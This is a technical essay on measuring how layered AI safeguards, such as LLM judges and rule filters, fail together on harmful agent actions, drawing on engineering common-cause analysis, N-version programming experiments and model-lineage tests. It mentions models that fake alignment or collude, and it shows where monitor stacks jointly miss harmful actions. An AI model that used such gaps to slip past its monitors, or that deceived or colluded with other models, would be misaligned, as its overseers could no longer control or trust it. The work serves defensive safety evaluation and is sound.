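SAE International's guideline ARP4761A, revised in 2023, describes several tasks that make up common-cause analysis for aircraft. In common-mode analysis, the assessor checks whether the failures beneath each AND gate in the fault trees really are independent. Two flight computers may have the same processor, for example, or the same technician may install both. In zonal analysis, the assessor examines everything installed in one part of the aircraft at a time, whatever its function, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours and for items that one leak or fire could destroy together. Another task is to consider particular outside threats, such as a bird strike.

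Zonal analysis can reveal links that a functional diagram leaves out. The equivalent for AI safeguards would be to list everything that runs on each server or under each user account. In the invented stack, the list for server 1 would include both the rule filter and judge A, even though they have different designers and work in different ways.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's diversity and defence-in-depth analysis in 1994. The assessor divides the plant's control and protection equipment into blocks and decides which are similar enough for one software fault to disable them all. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the assessor then assumes that those blocks fail together and checks whether the remaining equipment can still keep the consequences within limits. In 2023 the Commission widened its policy so that applicants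 can also use arguments about risk to justify other ways of dealing with such failures.

This approach does not require an estimate of how likely the joint failure is. In the invented stack, the company would assume that both judges fail and identify which safeguards are left. Only the rule filter remains, because the reviewer relies on judge A's summary. The company would then have to check whether the filter alone catches each kind of harm that matters.

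AI systems also change more often than reactors. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Their version covers failures of single components and failures that arise in networks of agents, including joint failures of agents built on the same model. They warn that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after a change to a prompt, policy, model or tool. A dependency table is therefore reliable only for the versions it describes.

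### Testing whether two models have a common origin

Most entries in a dependency table come from documents, which can be incomplete or wrong. A vendor may not disclose which base model it adapted, and researchers have found one pair of models with nearly identical errors but no stated relationship. Statistical tests can check a model's lineage directly.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually begin training with random weights. Each layer of the network contains many hidden units, which can be rearranged, along with their connections, without changing the output. There is therefore no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models that started from separate random weights. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, leaves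 the units largely in place.

The test pairs the units of the two models by similarity and checks whether paired units tend to be in the same positions. It produces a p-value, the probability of a correspondence at least this strong if the models had started independently. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 open models with the same architecture. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train its base model.

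Someone hiding a copy could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test. It matches the units twice, once with each of two internal signals that shuffling rearranges in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works for models with different architectures and can locate the parts they share. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its developer had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its output behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

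Both tests need the weights of both models, so only the developers can run them on most commercial judges, which customers can use only over the internet. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs less access to the suspected copy. It requires the order in which the original model saw its training examples, and either the probabilities that the suspected copy assigns to those examples or some text that it produced.

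The method works because language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a model that descends from another tends to assign higher probabilities to examples that came late in the original's training. The correlation between training order and probability is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, but with enough queries it can be detected clearly. In tests of more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from two open families, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

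The test is harder to run from text alone. One version looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training with the examples in a different order.

A positive result from Zhu and colleagues' tests means that the models' weights have a common origin. One model may descend from the other, both may descend from a third, or one may contain parts of the other. A positive result from Kuditipudi and colleagues' test ties a model or text to a particular training run. That test also showed that one widely used research model had almost certainly learned from a different version of its dataset than its documentation claimed, so a dependency table based on the documentation would have contained a wrong entry. A negative result is weaker evidence,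 since the tester may have made too few queries or someone may have disguised the copy.

Even a correct finding that two models have separate origins is weak evidence that they will fail differently. Zhu and colleagues count models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's output. To check for false positives, they trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their tests correctly found no common origin. Yet if both models were used as judges, they would share any gaps left by the dataset.

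Similar behaviour isn't a reliable sign of lineage either. Zhu and colleagues found that two unrelated models predicted text more like Llama 2 than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is a programming model descended from Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. An operator who replaces a judge's sibling with a model of separate lineage could therefore end up with a pair that behaves more alike.

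### Alignment techniques with common weaknesses

Inspection can also cover the methods that developers use to make models safe in the first place. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, Dung and Mai assess seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are close to current practice:

- RLHF trains a model on human ratings of its output.
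- RLAIF uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

Besides debate, the paper covers representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results.

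The table gives their assessment. A cross means the technique is vulnerable to the condition, a dash means it isn't, and a question mark means it's unclear.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking no easier than doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
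| RLAIF | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

Early deception means a model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training, for example on insecure code. Dangerous generalisation means a model behaves well in training but not in unfamiliar situations.

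The rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because in RLHF no AI system rates the output. Five conditions each threaten all three techniques, so if a developer combined the three, the table would give five single-member cut sets. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to all three techniques fitting into the same standard training process.

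Among the techniques that Dung and Mai consider affordable, debate and representation engineering complement each other best. Only dangerous generalisation threatens both. But both could also fail if early deception undermined representation engineering while the debaters colluded. These two conditions may not be independent, because a model that deceives its developers might also be willing to collude. It is also unclear whether the two techniques can work together in practice, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate.

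The paper's table and text disagree about iterated amplification. The table lists it as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, since AI systems that work on separate parts of a task could deceive the human or collude with one another. A later passage again names only debate and Scientist AI as free from the threat of early deception. Going by the text, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two, which weakens the paper's conclusion that it and Scientist AI have the fewest. Even in the table, representation engineering ties with iterated amplification at two.

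The paper also has smaller mismatches. The text counts capability gains as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks them as unclear. The discussion says at one point that representation engineering isn't prone to dangerous generalisation, which contradicts both the table and the earlier analysis.

Dung and Mai judged every entry from argument and published research, without testing the techniques together. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A cross means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, so two crosses in a column don't show how often both techniques would fail. The table is most useful for choosing which combinations to test.

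### What inspection can miss

An analyst can assess only the dependencies on the list. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) observes that standard methods, including failure mode and effects analysis, have trouble capturing links that aren't physical connections, such as electromagnetic interference between electronic parts. It suggests finding some of these links by simulating how failures spread through a system. For AI safeguards, a comparable link might be a phrase in one judge's output that changes how the next judge reads the case. A list of shared servers, accounts and base models would not reveal it.

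In the nuclear method, the assessor assumes a joint failure without identifying its cause, which helps account for causes that nobody thought to list. But the assessor still has to decide which components are similar enough to fail together. Safeguards with no matching entries may seem independent but still tend to fail on the same cases, like the separately written programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

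## Experiments with separately built programs and models

Inspection can show that two safeguards have different developers, base models and data, but not that they will miss different cases. To test whether separately built programs or models fail independently, researchers have run many of them on the same inputs and counted how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

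In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without communicating. A system then runs all the programs and takes the majority's output. Predictions of the system's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine.

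Each program read simulated radar data and evaluated 15 conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Many of the conditions were geometric, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

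Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. The average failure rate was 0.07%.

The experiment tested the hypothesis that the programs fail independently, each with a fixed probability *p*ᵢ on every input. Under this hypothesis, the probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). The probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way, and two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, the hypothesis predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above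 the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Drawing programs from two universities didn't prevent joint failures. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on the same inputs and 613 others, so stacking the Irvine program with the Virginia one would add no protection.

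Most pairs did better. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 702 inputs in a million on average, and that both programs in a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 0.4. Stacking a second program on the first would therefore cut the failure rate more than fiftyfold, but an operator who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about 36.

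Some joint failures happened because students made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared mistake doesn't always cause many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result in borderline cases. This made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

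About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that compilers and testing might catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI safeguards, debugging could improve each safeguard but make their remaining misses more alike.

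### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped originate N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson responded point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had produced different results. Six teams wrote programs in six languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

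Another criticism was that the students had worked casually and tested their programs poorly. But the programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, far below the 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that UCLA's inputs may have been unusually difficult. The critics also called the problem too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, UCLA's specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

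One of the former students objected to counting a failure whenever a majority of the programs fail, even if their wrong outputs differ. The student argued that a voter could notice the disagreement and reject all the outputs. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no output when one is needed. This issue doesn't arise for a stack of safeguards, because a harmful action gets through if every safeguard approves it, regardless of why each one approved it.

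The best answer to the critics came from a larger experiment led by NASA, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. The researchers, who included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the results again contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

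### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI systems that write and test software. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. A million inputs produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

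The excess is smaller than in 1986, nearly four times the expected number instead of ten times, but voting helped less because many more programs failed on the same input. Taking the majority of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, about threefold, compared with a nearly twentyfold cut in the failure rate in 1986. An average group of three failed on about 30% of the 429 inputs, roughly as expected if 18 of the 48 programs failed on each input. Counting joint failures hides this because the count is the same whether two programs fail on an input or forty do.

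Groups also differed widely from the average. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. An operator could therefore gain a lot by choosing the right group, but would need joint test results to identify it.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had concluded that none of the common faults they found came from ambiguity in their specification. Either way, a difficult or ambiguous specification is a dependency that all the programs share, and adding more programs does not remove it. Two AI judges that apply the same written policy share a similar dependency.

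### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Separate companies build language models for many purposes, so the models weren't designed to back each other up. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how similar these models' errors are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford University runs one, called HELM, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs the other. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

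The table gives the averages and the results of a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The last row combines the estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both err | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Expected from random choice | 0.33 | 0.127 |
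| Same company | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Same base architecture | not available | +0.08 |
| Both more accurate | +0.14 | +0.05 |

Models agreed on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a company or an architecture increased agreement further. More accurate models also made more similar errors on both leaderboards. Accuracy had a much larger effect than company on HELM, but the two effects were similar on the Hugging Face data, so their relative importance depends on the models and questions.

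On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on the same 22% or so of questions, roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87% agreement). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An operator who relied on company names would have counted them as diverse.

They also had 20 models rate 1,800 combinations of a résumé and a job description. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were again strongly correlated. In a simulation where 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If employers chose at random, the figure would be 0.3%. An applicant gets no interview only if every employer rejects them, just as a stack of safeguards fails only if every safeguard in it fails. But some applicants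 may have been unsuitable for the job, so some of the shared rejections could have been correct.

### Correcting for accuracy

To adjust for the agreement that accurate models reach simply by being right, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

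To find the observed agreement, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all questions. If each model puts all its probability on one option, the result is the share of questions on which they give the same answer.

Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, it is

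*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those where both happen to choose the same wrong option. When questions have different numbers of options, 1/(*k* − 1) is averaged over the questions.

Suppose two models give the same answer to 88% of four-option questions. If each is 90% accurate, chance agreement is about 81% and CAPA is 0.36. If each is 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.82. The same agreement rate is much stronger evidence of shared errors when the models are often wrong.

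Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models as judges. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

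Kim and colleagues suggest that such favouritism occurs because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. This dependence is between a judge and the model it checks, not between two safeguards. But if an operator adds a second judge that shares the error, both judges will approve the wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend. They found the trend stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but they did not establish its cause.

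Judges whose errors are more strongly correlated don't necessarily miss more cases together. Suppose two older judges each miss 30% of harmful cases and have a φ of 0.2, while two newer ones each miss 10% and have a φ of 0.5. Both judges miss the same harmful case 13.2% of the time in the older pair and 5.5% of the time in the newer pair, so the newer pair is safer. But multiplying the individual miss rates understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 5.5 for the newer pair, compared with about 1.5 for the older pair.

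### Forecasts and votes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77. Without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, the average was 0.78.

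The correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models are, because each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about the events and independently choose forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes those from earlier research instead of calculating them on the same questions. The résumé study has a similar problem, since it subtracts the same human rating from every model's score. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

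*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows joint failure more directly, by testing 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

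Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, and two of the models scored below 60%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%. But a vote among independent models with that average would have scored about 98%, so unequal quality alone can't explain the shortfall.

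At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which leaves five questions that all 15 got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the chance of all 15 missing any given question would be less than one in a billion. The questions themselves seem to have caused some of these failures. One depended on a document that the models didn't receive, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Safeguards that all lack the same evidence would likewise fail together, however different their models.

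The models' answers clustered by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers, for instance, were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These clusters are weak evidence about shared errors, because they also reflect agreement on correct answers.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that errors were only slightly less correlated between different companies' models than between models from the same company. In a pool of 15 models, the average error correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

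Chen also used a larger pool of 67 models to test whether correlations between pairs can predict how often every model fails. On a set of mathematics problems that required written answers, all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The result depends on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that pairwise figures can make a large stack look safer than it is.

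### From wrong answers to missed harms

Most of these studies differ from a test of safeguards in ways that affect the numbers. A safeguard reviewing a harmful action can err only by letting it through, so two safeguards that both err always make the same error, and Kim and colleagues' measure would always equal 1. The measure also doesn't capture how often both err, which determines the risk of a stack of safeguards.

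A tempting wrong option can raise agreement even between models that err on questions independently of each other. Suppose two such models are each 70% accurate, and every question has one wrong option that a model always picks when it errs. CAPA will be about 0.13 instead of 0, because it assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options. This could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. Weak models may guess among all the options, while stronger ones rule out the absurd ones and pick the same plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this.

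The problem disappears when there are only two options. If one ignores the models' probabilities, CAPA then compares only whether each model is right or wrong. If the two models are also equally accurate, CAPA equals the correlation between their errors, which is φ on a set of harmful cases.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports such a test, in which judges choose the better of two answers. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The average between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. Tempting multiple-choice options therefore can't fully explain why strong models make similar errors. On safety-related comparisons, however, the contrast between leading and open models was weaker, and the leading models were barely more accurate than the open ones.

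A difference this large could make a weaker judge the better backup. Suppose, using invented miss rates, that a leading judge misses 10% of harmful cases. If its backup is another leading judge that also misses 10%, and their φ is 0.42, both judges would miss the same 4.8% of harmful cases. If the backup is an open model that misses 25%, and their φ is 0.07, both would miss the same 3.4%. However, the weaker judge might also raise more false alarms.

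Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failure as well as exaggerate it. If dozens of models guess among four options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without giving options, for 12.7% of them, no model gave a correct answer. A panel of language models graded the answers, so this figure may include some shared grading errors.

Including harmless cases in a test can make independent safeguards look entangled or hide real entanglement. Suppose half the cases are harmful, two judges miss the same 10% of them, and each judge independently and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless cases. The correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5 across all cases but 1 on the harmful cases, where the second judge catches nothing that the first misses.

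Judges that refer cases to a human when unsure may still miss errors they share, because they can both be confident in the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions and were highly confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Harmful cases are also rare in normal use. Knight and Leveson needed a million inputs to study programs that failed on fewer than one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Developers of AI safeguards can make testing easier by collecting or writing harmful cases, and judges that miss 10% of these cases produce plenty of failures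 to study. But the mix of easy and hard cases affects φ, so the correlation measured on such a collection may differ from the correlation in real use.

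## Testing a set of safeguards on the same cases

The most direct way to measure how often safeguards fail together is to run them all on the same harmful cases and count the cases they all miss. Unlike a study of multiple-choice errors, this test measures the joint miss rate itself.

### The procedure

1. Collect harmful cases like those the stack will face, and harmless ones to measure false alarms. Label them without using the verdicts of the safeguards under test.
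2. Run every safeguard on every case, giving it only the information it would have in real use. Record each verdict and the exact version of any model that produced it.
3. Decide which verdicts count as misses, preferably before seeing the results. Then count the harmful cases that both members of each pair miss, and those that the whole stack misses.
4. For each pair, calculate φ and the highest value it could take with those two miss rates.
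5. Put a confidence interval on each joint miss rate.

Wrong labels can make independent safeguards look entangled. Suppose 2% of the cases labelled harmful are actually harmless, and two safeguards correctly let all of these through. If each safeguard independently misses 5% of the truly harmful cases, the measured joint miss rate will be 2.2% instead of 0.25%, and φ will be about 0.28 instead of 0. A few wrong labels distort the results more when the safeguards are better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels left the average correlation among ten judges between 0.208 and 0.226, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the cases anyway.

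For one of Yang's three collections, an independent annotator relabelled all 224 cases without seeing the original labels, and the collection includes only cases where the two labels matched. This makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous cases, where safeguards may be most likely to fail together.

Hints in the material can also distort the second step. When Yang showed one judge the human-written descriptions of the actions in this collection, the judge's misses fell from five to zero.

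### A worked example

Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose. Of these, 300 came from a benchmark that the rule layer's developers had used to tune it, and 630 from a collection that the same project wrote later. The other 189, mostly about cloud systems, came from a field that the rules didn't target. The stack should block 560 of the actions, allow 379, and only warn about 180. Yang left this last group out of the counts of misses and false alarms.

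The rule layer compares each action with 174 text patterns and uses no language model. The four judges were three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%), and the rule layer missed 75 (13.4%). These figures count a referral to a human as a catch. The table applies the procedure to two pairs.

| | Haiku and Opus | Rule layer and Opus |
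|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 29 | 7 |
| Only the first misses | 30 | 68 |
| Only the second misses | 30 | 52 |
| Neither misses | 471 | 433 |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Highest possible φ | 1 | 0.87 |
| Joint miss rate | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| 95% interval for the joint miss rate | 3.5% to 7.4% | 0.5% to 2.6% |

The rule layer and Opus have about as many joint misses as we would expect if their misses were independent. The two Claude judges, Opus and Haiku, have nearly five times the number expected under independence. The rule layer is the better backup for Opus on these cases, even though it misses more actions than Haiku does, and the intervals for the two pairs' joint miss rates don't overlap.

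### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To express such results as an amount of protection, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent safeguards. If *n* independent safeguards each missed a fraction *g* of harmful cases, their joint miss rate would be *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *P* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*).

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the actual miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. Yang calls the result the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and *P* is 0.052, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 layers. For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is 0.119 and *P* is 0.0125, which gives about 2.1 layers. The second figure is above two because the pair had slightly fewer joint misses than we would expect if their misses were independent.

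The lowest possible value, or floor, is ln(*p*) / ln(*g*), where *p* is the lower of the two miss rates, because the joint miss rate can't exceed *p*. The floor equals 1 when the two miss rates are the same and rises as they move apart. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

The floor matters most when one safeguard is very weak. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97 layers, close to the score for perfect independence, but the floors for these pairs were already between 1.83 and 1.88. The blocklist would have scored almost as well if it had caught nothing that the judge missed.

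When a referral counts as a miss, any two of the four judges are worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge is worth between 1.9 and 2.1. Pairs that include the judge from a third company, DeepSeek, are worth 1.3 layers, so choosing judges from different companies gains little. All five main safeguards together are worth about 2.8 layers. They let through two of the 560 harmful actions, roughly 90 times the rate predicted by multiplying their miss rates.

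By this measure, two safeguards with a φ of 0.3 are worth 1.43 layers if each misses 10% of cases, but only 1.26 if each misses 1%.

The number of effective votes is a similar-looking measure, but it applies to votes instead of stacks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ between their errors was 0.391. With *k* judges, the number of effective votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), which here gives about 2.2. This measures how much averaging the judges' votes reduces random error, not how often all the judges fail together. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and Yang's formula would count them as about 2.6 layers.

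### How many cases a test needs

If a test of *n* cases finds no joint misses, an operator can be 95% confident only that the true joint miss rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint miss in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If a test of 600 harmful actions includes only 50 that leak passwords, finding no joint misses among those 50 shows only that the joint miss rate for password leaks is probably no more than about 6%.

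In Yang's tuning collection, no harmful action got past both the rule layer and any judge. But the collection contains only 129 harmful actions, so the joint miss rate could still be about 2.3%. The rule layer alone missed 6.2% of them. A judge that independently missed 10% would share less than one miss with it on average. A count of zero therefore fits independence, but it doesn't rule out a joint miss rate more than three times what independence would give.

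The less often safeguards miss harmful cases, the more cases a test needs to detect joint misses. If two judges each miss 1% of harmful cases and have a φ of 0.3, their joint miss rate is 0.31%, and a test with 560 harmful cases has an 18% chance of finding no joint misses. An operator would need about 1,000 harmful cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 questions, but Kohli's judges were each wrong on roughly a third of them.

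Finding no correlation also doesn't establish independence. Yang tried to establish it between the rule layer and each judge using odds ratios. The odds ratio is the odds that one safeguard misses a case when the other misses it, divided by the odds that it misses a case when the other catches it. It equals 1 if the two are independent. Yang required the whole 90% interval for this ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, and no pair passed after a correction for testing several pairs. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses, and their interval ran from 0.31 to 10.

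A looser requirement, that φ be shown to lie between −0.3 and 0.3, proved useless. All four pairs of the rule layer and a judge met it, but so did the pair GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which clearly tended to miss the same actions. Yang had said beforehand that such a result would disqualify the requirement. Yang concludes that the test detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but didn't establish independence.

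### What each added safeguard catches

An operator deciding whether to add a safeguard needs to know how many cases it catches that the existing safeguards miss. If a referral counts as a miss, 32 of the harmful actions in Yang's test got past all three Claude judges. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rule layer caught 28. Adding GPT-5.5 would therefore leave 19 misses, while adding the rule layer would leave four.

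Yang repeated the comparison for every set of three judges. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught a total of 86 actions that the judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. Some actions are counted more than once because the sets overlap. If referrals count as catches, the totals are much closer, at 31 and 21.

A safeguard's miss rate when tested alone poorly predicted how much it added to the other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions that had got past three judges. Nearly all the actions the new rules caught were ones that every judge already caught. The crude blocklist missed 86% of harmful actions but added nine catches across the four sets. An operator who chose upgrades by testing each safeguard alone would have added the cloud rules and rejected the blocklist.

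The rule layer did much worse outside the area it was built for. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the project's first two collections but 53% in the collection about cloud systems (46 of 87). Even if its misses there were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of what the judge missed. On the 630-case collection, pairing the rule layer with a judge let through significantly fewer harmful actions than pairing two judges in all 12 comparisons. On the cloud collection, it let through fewer in only one of 12.

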